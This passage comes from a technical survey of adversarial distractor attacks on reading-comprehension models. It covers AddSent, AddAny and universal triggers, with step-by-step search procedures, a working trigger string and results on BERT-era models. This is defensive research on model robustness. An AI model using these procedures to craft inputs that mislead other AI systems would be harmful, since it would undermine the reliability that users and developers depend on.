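Jia and Liang call the choice of position somewhat arbitrary. They avoided the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and the middle because a sentence there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. For example, if a sentence about Jeff Dean came between "Elway won the game." and "He was 38.", "He" would seem to mean Dean, and the correct answer might change.

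The distractor's position makes little difference to a system trained without distractors. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), Wang and Bansal tested a stronger version of BiDAF that scored 84.65 on unaltered passages. Its F1 score was 42.45 with the distractor at the end, 41.46 with it at the beginning, and 40.48 with it at a random position, so special weight on the last sentence does not explain the system's failures. Position does matter if the system trains on passages with the distractor at the end, because it can learn to ignore the last sentence.

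### Worst sentence or random sentence

Step 4 leaves a set S of approved sentences for each passage. AddSent tries all of them on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer:

s* = argmin over s in S of v((p + s, q, a), f)

Here p + s is the passage with sentence s added at the end, and v is again system f's F1 score on a passage, question and answer. AddOneSent picks a random sentence from S without querying the system.

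Suppose a passage has three approved sentences, and the system's F1 scores with them are 100, 60 and 0. AddSent records the lowest score, 0. AddOneSent records the score for one sentence chosen at random, which is about 53 on average. AddSent thus measures whether any of the approved sentences can mislead the system, while AddOneSent estimates the effect of a typical one.

AddOneSent is also better for comparing systems, because every system reads the same passages, whereas AddSent may pick a different sentence for each system. Both tests use a system's original score on any passage that has no approved distractor, so the averages slightly understate how much an added distractor lowers scores.

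### Results on sixteen systems

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set. They built the method using four systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies of a model. They then tested twelve other systems that they had not used to build the method. The table gives F1 scores for some of the systems and the mean of all sixteen.

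| System | Unaltered | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Mean of all sixteen | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |

Every system lost nearly half its score or more on AddSent. Picking one distractor sentence at random lowered scores about three quarters as much as picking the most damaging one, so most of the effect doesn't depend on trying several sentences. Sentences that caused errors in one system also tended to cause errors in others.

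The four development systems and the other twelve started with nearly the same mean score, but the four fell to 31.3 and the twelve to about 38. Jia and Liang may have fitted the method slightly to the four systems they developed it on, but most of the effect carried over to the other twelve.

The ranking also changed. The Dynamic Chunk Reader was almost 11 points behind the BiDAF ensemble on unaltered passages but 3.6 points ahead on AddSent. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best on AddSent, by about 6 points. Jia and Liang hypothesize that Mnemonic Reader did better because it has a layer that compares distant parts of the passage, which may help it gather all the evidence for the correct answer.

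### How people did

Three crowdworkers answered each question by copying text from the passage, and Jia and Liang took the majority answer. People had an F1 score of 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

The 13.1-point drop on AddSent exaggerates how much the distractors misled people. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and people make occasional mistakes on any passage. Suppose a group of three people gets 5% of questions wrong for reasons unrelated to the added sentence. If five such groups read the same passage and err independently, the chance that at least one group errs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Keeping the worst result would then lower human accuracy from 95% to 77% even without a distractor.

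A trained system normally gives the same answer for the same passage every time, so repeated attempts don't lower its score in this way. AddOneSent uses only one version per question, so it is the fairer comparison. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost an average of 28.8.

Jia and Liang also looked at questions that people had answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly on the altered one. Only 27.3% of these wrong answers came from the added sentence. The distractors misled some readers, but most of the new mistakes seem to have been ordinary ones.

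### Whether the added sentences were valid

Jia and Liang checked 100 random passages on which AddSent had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. A reader could take the added sentence as an answer to the question in only one of them. In that passage, AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence still contradicted the correct answer.

Step 1 allows this mistake because neighbouring words in GloVe may name rivals, like "ABC" and "NBC", or nearly the same thing, like "Muslim" and "Islamic", and the program can't distinguish the two. Here the crowdworkers missed the problem too.

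They also found seven small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." None of them made a sentence hard to understand.

One bad sentence in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even 5% would explain only a small part of the systems' failures. The rate is probably lower over all passages than among failures, because a distractor that answers the question is more likely to produce an answer that counts as wrong.

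Invalid distractor sentences matter more as systems improve. Wang and Bansal examined the remaining errors of a system they had trained to resist distractors. In 46 cases it still chose an answer from the added sentence, and some of those sentences were malformed and did answer the question. A tester who finds few failures should therefore check them by hand again, because an error rate measured on weaker systems may not apply to those failures.

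### How the systems failed

In 96.6% of the four development systems' failures, the system chose an answer from the added sentence. Jia and Liang counted a failure only if the system had given the exact correct answer on the original passage.

In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF system gave an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the first and last words of an answer separately, so the predicted end could fall in the distractor while the start stayed in the original text. Match-LSTM works in a similar way but has a fixed rule against long answers.

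Among 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, 75 distractors had a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date. Some had more than one kind of change. These counts cover only distractors that caused a failure. Determining which kind of change is most effective would also require the same counts for distractors that didn't cause one.

Jia and Liang did make such a comparison for two other properties, and both made the BiDAF ensemble more robust:

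| Property | Ensemble stayed correct | Ensemble failed |
|---|---|---|
| The question and original passage share an exact four-word phrase | 41.5% | 21.0% |
| The question has eight words or fewer | 32.7% | 11.8% |

When the original passage shares an exact phrase with the question, the distractor has to match the question even more closely to mislead the system. Short questions also help the system, because AddSent always changes at least one word. If the question is "Who founded Prague?", replacing "Prague" leaves only "founded" for the distractor to share with it, while one change to a long question leaves many matching words. One would expect both patterns from a system that looks for the sentence with the most words in common with the question.

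The share of errors that a distractor causes depends on which errors the tester counts. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report that ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters, chose the distractor in only 20.7% of its errors. They counted every wrong answer, including answers to questions the model would have got wrong anyway and partly right answers such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", so their figure is not comparable with the 96.6%.

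They also link 40.4% of the errors to negation and conclude that the model ignores words such as "not". But they don't report how often negation appears in the questions the model got right. If negation were just as common there, it would not explain the errors.

### Distractors written by exam authors

The fake answers in AddSent are often absurd, since nobody would expect Central Park to have a television division. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, used more tempting ones. They worked with RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams. Each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, which people wrote to mislead students. Their program works as follows:

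1. Replace the nouns and numbers in the question with the nearest words in GloVe.
2. Replace one adjective, adverb or verb with its antonym. The limit is one because two reversals can cancel out, as when "likely to obey" becomes "unlikely to disobey".
3. If neither step changed anything, insert "not". This happened with 28.9% of the questions.
4. Join the altered question to one of the wrong options, chosen at random.
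5. Insert the result at a random place in the passage.
6. Repeat the process with different replacement words and another wrong option.

In one passage, a boy named Everett asks a town councillor, Mr. Hanson, to pay for a skateboard park. The question is "Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to _". The program added "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children" and, further down, "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood." Building an art centre and beautifying the neighbourhood are both among the wrong options.

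The table gives the percentage of questions that four pretrained models answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Unaltered | With two distractors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5 | 25.5 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 62.3 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 69.2 |

BERT did no better than guessing. The models that did best on unaltered passages also lost the least. But besides taking its wrong answers from a different source than AddSent, the test adds two sentences, puts them anywhere in the passage and uses them without anyone correcting them. Without a comparison that changes only the answers, the results don't show how much the exam authors' wording contributed.

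Si and colleagues gave professional annotators 50 of the altered questions. The annotators found 98% of them answerable and answered 89.8% correctly, compared with 100% on 50 original questions. Si and colleagues attribute the mistakes to ordinary misreading of the original text. They may be right, but the annotators made about five mistakes on the altered questions and none on the originals, and samples this small can't rule out that the distractors misled some of them.

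### What failure says about understanding

Jia and Liang built the test because they doubted that high scores on SQuAD meant that systems understood the passages. They conclude that ordinary tests overrate systems that rely on superficial cues, and they think it unlikely that the systems of 2017 had "true language understanding". The error analysis supports the first conclusion. A reader who checked which division or quarterback a sentence was about would reject the distractor, as most people did. The systems mostly took their answers from it, and did so more often when it shared more words with the question.

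A narrower explanation is that systems could do well on SQuAD without checking that the text supports their answers. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that every SQuAD question has an answer in its passage, so a system can simply choose the text that seems most related to the question. Wang and Bansal add that most answers lie in sentences built much like the question. If the most similar sentence held the answer to 95% of the training questions, for example, always picking that sentence would fail on only 5% of them, so training would do little to teach a system anything else.

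If a system fails because of its training data, different data should help without any change to the system's design. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) use this idea in a diagnostic method called *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train a system briefly on a few examples from the difficult test, then measure it again on both the original test and the difficult one. If it now does well on both, the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the system probably can't handle the problem. If its score on the original test falls, the difficult examples may conflict with the original data, and the result is harder to interpret.

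The method gave clear results on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. After training on 100 examples, one system recovered more than 90% of the performance it had lost to the irrelevant phrase "and true is true", but training on misspelled examples barely helped.

With 400 distractor examples, BiDAF recovered more than 60% of the score it had lost, but its score on unaltered passages fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues think it probably learned that the distractor always comes last. Its improvement may therefore be weak evidence that it had learned to tell a relevant sentence from a merely similar one.

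#### Training with unanswerable questions

In SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues extended the dataset with more than 50,000 questions that the passages don't answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look answerable, and each passage contains a plausible wrong answer. A system trained on them has to learn to check whether the passage supports an answer.

Tran and colleagues tested whether this training also helps against distractors. They trained the same three models on each version of SQuAD and added AddOneSent-style distractors. The table gives F1 scores on answerable questions. For the scores in the last column, the model could not reply that the question was unanswerable.

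| Model | Training questions | Unaltered | With distractor | With distractor, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | answerable only | 88.4 | 63.8 | – |
| BERT | both kinds | 78.4 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | answerable only | 91.5 | 70.5 | – |
| RoBERTa | both kinds | 84.8 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | answerable only | 91.5 | 68.6 | – |
| SpanBERT | both kinds | 85.8 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

The extra training changed the kind of mistake the models made, although at first it seems to have made them worse. When RoBERTa had trained only on answerable questions, the distractor changed 24.5% of all its answers from right to wrong. After RoBERTa had trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions, the distractor changed only 8.0% from right to wrong, but it changed another 20.5% from right to "unanswerable". RoBERTa had often learned to reject the distractor but not to go back to the correct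 answer.

When the models had to answer, those trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions scored 5 to 7 points higher than the others. They still scored 15 to 19 points lower than on unaltered passages, so the lack of unanswerable questions in training explains only part of the weakness.

#### Training with two answers

Models trained on SQuAD also learn to assume that a question has at most one answer in the passage. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) tested whether this assumption makes the models vulnerable. They gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, synthetic answer and used a new loss function. The table shows the mean F1 scores of the same three models on answerable questions.

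| Training | Unaltered | With distractor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 55.4 | 27.9 |
| New loss function only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 28.2 |
| New loss function and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 9.9 |

The new loss function alone didn't help, so the improvement came from the second answers. They reduced the drop by almost two thirds, but the models scored about 5 points lower on unaltered answerable questions than with ordinary training. Because the models' design stayed the same, this is the best evidence that much of the failure comes from patterns learned from the training data.

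#### Where the narrower explanation falls short

The training data explains why a system learned to match words, but matching words is still what it learned. People can handle the distractors without practising on them. If a system needs special training to reject a sentence about the wrong quarterback, then before that training it was not checking which quarterback the sentence was about.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also found that the weakness of 2018 systems went beyond the sentences AddSent produces. They trained and tested systems on two sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. A program wrote the unanswerable questions in one set, using the word replacements from AddSent's first step, and crowdworkers wrote those in the other. The best system scored 89.6 on the program's set but only 67.6 on the crowdworkers' set, where people scored 89.0. Systems could easily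 spot the program's edits after training on them, but training on the crowdworkers' questions did not close the gap with human performance.

Word matching also caused errors when the passage was unchanged. Si and colleagues replaced the wrong options in RACE with phrases from the passage. ALBERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 52.0%, while annotators answered 95.9% of the questions correctly. The drop can't be due to an unfamiliar sentence in the passage, though the new options did look different from those in training.

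Success on distractors does not prove understanding either. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trained BERT only on examples in which a change had altered the meaning. This made the model less overstable but much more oversensitive. Its F1 score on examples reworded with synonyms was 26.4, compared with 73.1 after ordinary training.

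Both explanations can be true of the 2017 systems, which relied heavily on matching words and got better SQuAD scores for it. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that neural networks can't learn to do better. Tran and colleagues note that later language models scored higher than humans on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

#### Old results and newer systems

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects that researchers often cite Jia and Liang's result as if it described current systems. One example is a 2020 paper by Linzen, which uses it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". The sixteen systems came before modern pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of general text. By 2019, pretrained models had already halved the error on AddSent:

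| System | Year | Unaltered | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. For AddSent, the last point applies most strongly to the four systems used during its development.

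Models have improved on AddSent, but unevenly. In the doctoral dissertation *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), Jia reports that a leading model of the time scored 92 on unaltered passages but 61 on AddSent. XLNet-Base scored higher on AddSent, despite a lower score on unaltered passages.

Differences in scoring may explain some of these inconsistencies. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report that the exact-match score of ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, fell from 85.5 to 68.9 on AddSent. Exact match gives no credit for partly correct answers. One of their breakdowns covers 3,560 items, but Jia and Liang sampled only 1,000 questions, so Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh seem to have counted each version of a passage separately. An average over all versions is usually higher than a score that keeps only the worst version for each question, so it helps to check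 which one each study reports before comparing AddSent scores.

Later language models are still vulnerable to longer distractors. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when it was given four plausible but misleading paragraphs along with the real evidence.

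## Searching for distractors word by word: AddAny and universal triggers

AddAny searches for a string of ten words, grammatical or not, that makes a system answer wrongly. It doesn't need AddSent's rules or crowdworkers. It lowered the mean F1 score of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7, but the strings are gibberish and lose most of their effect on other systems. A 2019 method called universal triggers uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to find a single phrase that works on many passages.

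### How AddAny works

For each question, Jia and Liang run the following search:

1. Draw ten words at random from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English text, and add them to the end of the passage.
2. Pick one of the ten positions at random. Draw 20 new common words, and add every word of the question to this list of candidates.
3. Put each candidate in that position, leave the other nine words alone, and run the system on the result.
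4. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1 score.
5. Stop if the system's most probable answer now has an F1 score of 0. Otherwise move to another position, and make up to six rounds of all ten.

If three rounds bring no success, the search adds four more random strings and works on all of them in parallel.

Expected F1 is the average score of the system's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

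expected F1 = Σ P(answer) · F1(answer)

Suppose the correct answer is "John Elway", and a system assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "John Elway", 0.2 to "Elway" and 0.1 to "Jeff Dean". These answers have F1 scores of 100, 67 and 0, so expected F1 is 70 + 13 + 0 = 83. A new word in the string changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which lowers expected F1 to 63. The most probable answer is still "John Elway", so a tester who saw only final answers would record a score of 100 both times and have no reason to keep the new word.

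AddAny needs the system's output probabilities, but not the gradients that HotFlip uses. Some of the systems in the AddSent test did not provide probabilities, so Jia and Liang ran AddAny only on the four they had used for development.

### Results on four systems

Jia and Liang also tried a variant, AddCommon, that runs the same search without adding the question's words to the candidates. The table gives F1 scores.

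| Test | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The mean score was 46.1 on AddCommon and 6.7 on AddAny, so letting the search use the question's words lowered it by another 39 points. This fits the evidence from AddSent that the systems relied on resemblance to the question. A small part of the gap may come from AddAny having more candidate words to choose from at each position.

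Word matching doesn't easily explain the AddCommon result. AddCommon's strings can share words such as "what" or "in" with the question, but rarely a name or a date. They still lowered scores nearly as much as AddOneSent's randomly picked distractor sentences, which reduced the same four systems' mean score to 43.4.

### Transfer between systems

Jia and Liang then tested each system on the passages they had built to attack the others. The table gives the F1 scores, with a column for each system targeted in the search and a row for each system that answered.

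| System that answered | Built against Match-LSTM, single | Built against Match-LSTM, ensemble | Built against BiDAF, single | Built against BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AddSent** | | | | |
| Match-LSTM, single | 27.3 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 33.4 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| BiDAF, single | 40.3 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 39.1 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
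| **AddAny** | | | | |
| Match-LSTM, single | 7.6 | 44.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 54.1 | 11.7 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| BiDAF, single | 57.1 | 50.4 | 4.8 | 25.0 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 60.9 | 54.8 | 46.4 | 2.7 |

Systems averaged an F1 score of 31.3 on AddSent passages built against themselves and 36.1 on those built against a different system. For AddAny, the averages were 6.7 and 51.0. AddSent passages kept about 90% of their effect when used on a different system, while AddAny passages kept little more than a third.

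AddAny's stopping rule may contribute to this. The search ends as soon as its target gives a wrong answer, so many strings may be barely strong enough to fool that system. Strings built against the BiDAF ensemble worked best on other systems, lowering the single BiDAF system's score to 25.0, perhaps because they had to mislead several trained copies at once.

The 51.0 is also higher than AddOneSent's 43.4, so if a tester can't query a system, a randomly chosen approved distractor sentence is likely to lower its score more than gibberish found by searching against another system.

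*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) extended the AddSent half of the table to pretrained models. RoBERTa-Large had an accuracy of 85.8% on unaltered passages and 67.6% on passages with sentences chosen to fool the BiDAF ensemble. With a random approved sentence, its accuracy was 70.3%, so choosing the sentences to fool BiDAF lowered accuracy by less than 3 more points. Choosing them to fool RoBERTa-Large itself lowered its accuracy to 61.5%. AddSent's sentences transfer well mainly because most of them are misleading even when they aren't chosen to fool a particular model.

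### Is gibberish a fair test?

AddAny's search does not prevent a string from contradicting the correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 random strings that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found no contradictions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

They did not test people on AddAny, because the search would have needed far too many human answers. They could have run a simpler test by showing people the finished strings from the search on BiDAF. That would have shown whether gibberish distracts people at all, though it would not have found the worst string for each reader.

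The closest evidence on how people handle such sentences comes from *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019). Its program encodes a sentence as numbers, uses the gradient to adjust them until the system makes a mistake, and decodes them back into words. The resulting sentences are often ungrammatical, such as "Majority rule reconstructed but our citizens." With the more damaging version of the program, BiDAF's F1 score fell from 70.6 to 17.6, while crowdworkers' fell from 91.0 to 82.9.

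Most of the crowdworkers' wrong answers did not come from the added sentence. Some came from the scoring, which broke tied votes at random. When Wang and colleagues broke ties in favour of the answer closest to the correct one, the human score on altered passages rose to 89.2. The same rule might have raised the score on the original passages too, so the true drop is probably between 2 and 8 points. People would probably find AddAny's strings at least as easy to ignore as the added sentence, since the strings don't resemble statements.

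Whether bad grammar matters depends on the purpose of the test. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* lists four conditions that a tester may impose on an edit: it preserves the meaning, stays grammatical, changes few characters, and doesn't make readers suspicious. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar, but grammar may not matter in an illegally copied PDF, because the people who download it may know that someone has altered it and not care.

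Zhang and colleagues accept ungrammatical examples only when they are used to make a model more robust. That rule makes sense for attacks that must go unnoticed, but it is too strict for testing whether a system can find an answer that is still in the passage.

Even so, AddAny is weaker evidence about reading comprehension than AddSent. A system that answers "Jeff Dean" after reading an AddSent distractor has mistaken a statement about one quarterback for a statement about another. AddAny strings are not statements, and systems trained on Wikipedia passages had never needed to handle such text, so the score of 6.7 mainly measures how far a persistent search can lower a system's performance.

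### One phrase for many passages

AddAny builds a new string for every question. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looks instead for a single phrase that, when added to any passage, makes the model give a chosen answer to any question of a given type. Anyone can then reuse the phrase without access to the model.

For "when" questions, the chosen answer was "january 2014". The search looks for the trigger t that makes this answer most likely on average:

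t* = argmin over t of the mean of L(target, f(t; x))

Here *x* is a passage with its question, and *t; x* is the same input with the trigger *t* in front of the passage. *L* is the loss for the target answer. The search minimises this loss, whereas HotFlip maximises the loss for the correct answer.

To replace the word at position i, the search uses HotFlip's difference of derivatives, applied to word vectors:

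best replacement = argmin over w in V of (w − wᵢ) · g

V is the set of vectors for all words in the vocabulary, wᵢ is the current word's vector, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, averaged over a batch of examples. Averaging favours words that help on many passages over words that help on only one.

For the SQuAD triggers, the procedure is:

1. Fix the target answer inside a ten-word trigger and fill the other places with "the".
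2. Put the trigger in front of every passage in a batch and compute the average gradient.
3. Go through the free positions from left to right. At each one, use the formula to shortlist 20 words for each trigger in the beam.
4. Run the model on the batch with each resulting trigger, and keep the five with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat with new batches.

Wallace and colleagues built the triggers on 2,000 questions held out from the training data and tested them on the development set. For "when" questions, the search returned the trigger "; its time about january 2014 when may did british".

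### Success rates on SQuAD

An attack counted as successful only if the system's answer matched the target exactly. The table gives success rates for triggers built against a single BiDAF system. The figures in brackets are for the target answer without the words around it.

| Question type | Questions | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 713 | 44.0% (28.6%) | 20.8% (19.2%) | 31.4% (26.5%) | 18.0% (7.7%) |
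| Where | 478 | 46.7% (16.9%) | 9.4% (5.4%) | 5.9% (0.6%) | 9.4% (0.2%) |
| Who | 1,109 | 48.3% (13.8%) | 21.9% (14.5%) | 4.2% (1.0%) | 15.4% (10.4%) |
| Why | 155 | 31.6% (0.6%) | 14.2% (3.2%) | 49.7% (12.9%) | 20.6% (0.0%) |

The last three columns measure transfer. QANet has a different design from BiDAF, ELMo supplies word vectors that depend on the context, and the last system also takes each word's characters as input.

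The figures in brackets are needed to judge transfer. The "when" trigger fooled QANet on 20.8% of questions, but the bare date fooled it on 19.2%, so the words found by the search added almost nothing. They added much more on BiDAF itself, and on "why" questions with the ELMo system.

Building the triggers against two BiDAF systems at once improved transfer in seven of the nine cases for "who", "when" and "where" questions. The largest gain was for "where" questions on the ELMo system, from 5.9% to 30.7%. Wallace and colleagues also improved the triggers by deleting words and using the ELMo system's responses to pick the best version. The shortened trigger "its january 2014 when did" succeeded on 42.8% of "when" questions.

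These rates aren't comparable with AddAny's results, because AddAny tailors its string to each question and counts any wrong answer as a success, while a trigger has to produce one particular answer on questions that weren't used in the search.

### Why the triggers work

The words around the target seem to lead the model to choose an answer of the right type placed among them. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "january 2014" with "april 2015" and kept the other words, the trigger succeeded on 45.3% of "when" questions. Changing "new york" to "los angeles" gave 49.2% on "where" questions. Both rates are slightly higher than with the original targets.

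In another test, they cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". This left BiDAF with only the type of answer to look for, and the triggers fooled it every time on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of the time on "why" questions. With the full questions, the triggers had failed in about half of the cases.

Typical neighbouring words do not fully explain the effect. Wallace and colleagues found the words that occur unusually often next to dates in SQuAD passages and built 20 triggers from random selections of them. The best reached a success rate of 29.1% on "when" questions, barely more than the date alone. Word order and position also matter. Shuffling the words surrounding the date in the trigger built against two systems reduced its success rate from 39.4% to an average of 21.2%. Moving the original trigger to the end of the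 passage reduced it to 13.9%.

### Triggers that change the correct answer

Triggers also work on classifiers, but there the added words can more easily change the correct label. One model was tested on sentence pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so the model had learned a shortcut. But the word can negate a sentence, so some of the altered pairs may really be contradictions.

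For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues banned words that express sentiment. Their search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the search and found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which reduced accuracy from 91% to 9%. Picking the most harmful of some randomly drawn words was almost as effective, producing "pointless sooooo lifeless" and reducing accuracy to 11%. A review that opens with such words is no longer clearly positive, so the 2026 figures overstate the classifier's weakness.

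Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried to make triggers read more naturally by allowing only common grammatical patterns and penalising phrases to which a language model assigned low probability. One result, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is easier to read but even more clearly a negative opinion, so the better grammar did not make the test more valid.

### Triggers against pretrained models

Pretrained models can still fail on triggers, depending on the task. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a five-word trigger cut DistilBERT's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 0.4%. In question answering, Wang and colleagues found that universal triggers made BiDAF give their chosen answer on 21.2% of questions, but BERT on only 1.4%. However, nonsense sentences that their own program built for each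 passage made BERT give the chosen answer 43.4% of the time.

A trigger can also lower a model's score without producing the chosen answer. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) compared BERT with a model that matches each part of the question to a part of the passage. Every trigger lowered BERT's score more than the matching model's, which fell by only about 2% on "who" and "where" questions. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the matching model scored lower than other systems designed to resist distractors.

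Later searches for prompts against chat models used the same gradient step, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

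## The cost of the search in queries, time and labour

To test one question, AddSent runs the model at most five times, while AddAny may run it more than 5,000 times. AddSent needs so few runs because people have already written and checked its sentences. A tester choosing between methods has to weigh queries and computing time against human labour.

### Why testers can't try every edit

With a 70-character alphabet, there are about 95 million ways to flip two characters in a 200-character text and about 430 billion ways to flip three. HotFlip's limit of 10% allows 20 flips in a text of this length, which can be made in about 10⁶⁴ ways. Testing them all at a trillion texts per second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

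Insertions and deletions add more. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give limits for the number of texts within k edits of a text with L characters, where |V| is the size of the alphabet:

(|V|^(k+1) − 1) / (|V| − 1) ≤ number of texts ≤ [(|V| + 1) · (2(L + k) − 1)]^k

The upper limit comes from Charmer's notation, in which an edit puts one of |V| + 1 symbols in one of at most 2(L + k) − 1 positions. This limit counts some texts more than once. For one edit to the 200-character text, it is 71 × 401 = 28,471. For 20 edits, the lower limit is about 8 × 10³⁶ and the upper limit is about 7 × 10⁸⁹. Even the lower limit is too large for an exhaustive search.

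Abad Rocamora and colleagues also cite a 2019 proof by Lei and colleagues that finding the most damaging edits is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are mathematically simple. No known method is guaranteed to find these edits quickly, so any practical search may miss some.

### What HotFlip saves

Without gradients, a beam search would have to run the model on every possible flip to every text in the beam. With beam width b and r edits, that takes about b · r · L · |V| queries. For a beam of 10 and 20 edits to the 200-character text, the total is

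10 × 20 × 200 × 70 = 2,800,000

HotFlip needs b · r forward passes and the same number of backward passes, or 200 of each. Even if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the total work equals that of 600 queries, a reduction of more than 4,000-fold.

Both totals assume that the search uses its whole budget. HotFlip changed about eight characters on average in a text of this length, which would take about 80 passes of each kind. An exhaustive beam search would also stop early, so the ratio between the two totals stays about the same. This ratio grows with the length of the text because it depends on L · |V|, the number of flips that one gradient can rank. However, the gradient gives estimates instead of true losses, so the tester may pick a worse edit.

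Insertions and deletions take longer to score than flips because they shift the letters after them. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that generating them is n times slower, where n is the largest number of characters allowed in a word. An implementation can avoid much of this extra work by reusing terms that the scores share. For example, inserting a letter before the "a" in "bank" and inserting one before the "n" both move the "k" one place to the right, so both scores include the same term for the "k". A running total from the end of the word gives the shared terms for every insertion point in one pass.

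The saving in queries doesn't always mean a saving in time. In their work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared gradient-guided edits with random ones on the task of removing a chosen word from the output:

| Source language | Queries with the gradient | Queries with random edits |
|---|---|---|
| French | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The query counts seem to be totals for a whole test set of about 1,100 sentences, which would mean about two queries per French sentence with the gradient and eight without. The two methods took about the same time, so each query with the gradient must have taken roughly four times as long. The gradient method also has to run backward passes and sort the estimates. Anyone who can compute gradients already has a copy of the model, so running time usually matters more to them than the number of queries.

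### Counting AddAny and AddSent

For a question of 11 different words, AddAny tries 31 candidates in each of ten positions, the 11 question words and 20 common ones. One pass over the string therefore takes 310 queries, and three passes take 930. If all three fail, the search adds four new strings and makes up to three more passes over all five, which takes up to another 5 × 3 × 310 = 4,650 queries. AddAny therefore uses at most 5,580 queries. AddCommon, which leaves out the question's words, uses at most 3,600.

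A search that succeeds in the first pass uses at most 310 queries, so the average may be far below the maximum. Even so, Jia and Liang limited their tests to 1,000 questions because AddAny and AddCommon could take thousands of queries each. In the worst case, 1,000 questions of this length would take 5.6 million queries per system. A tester would also have to repeat the search for each new system, since the strings lose most of their effect on systems they weren't built to target.

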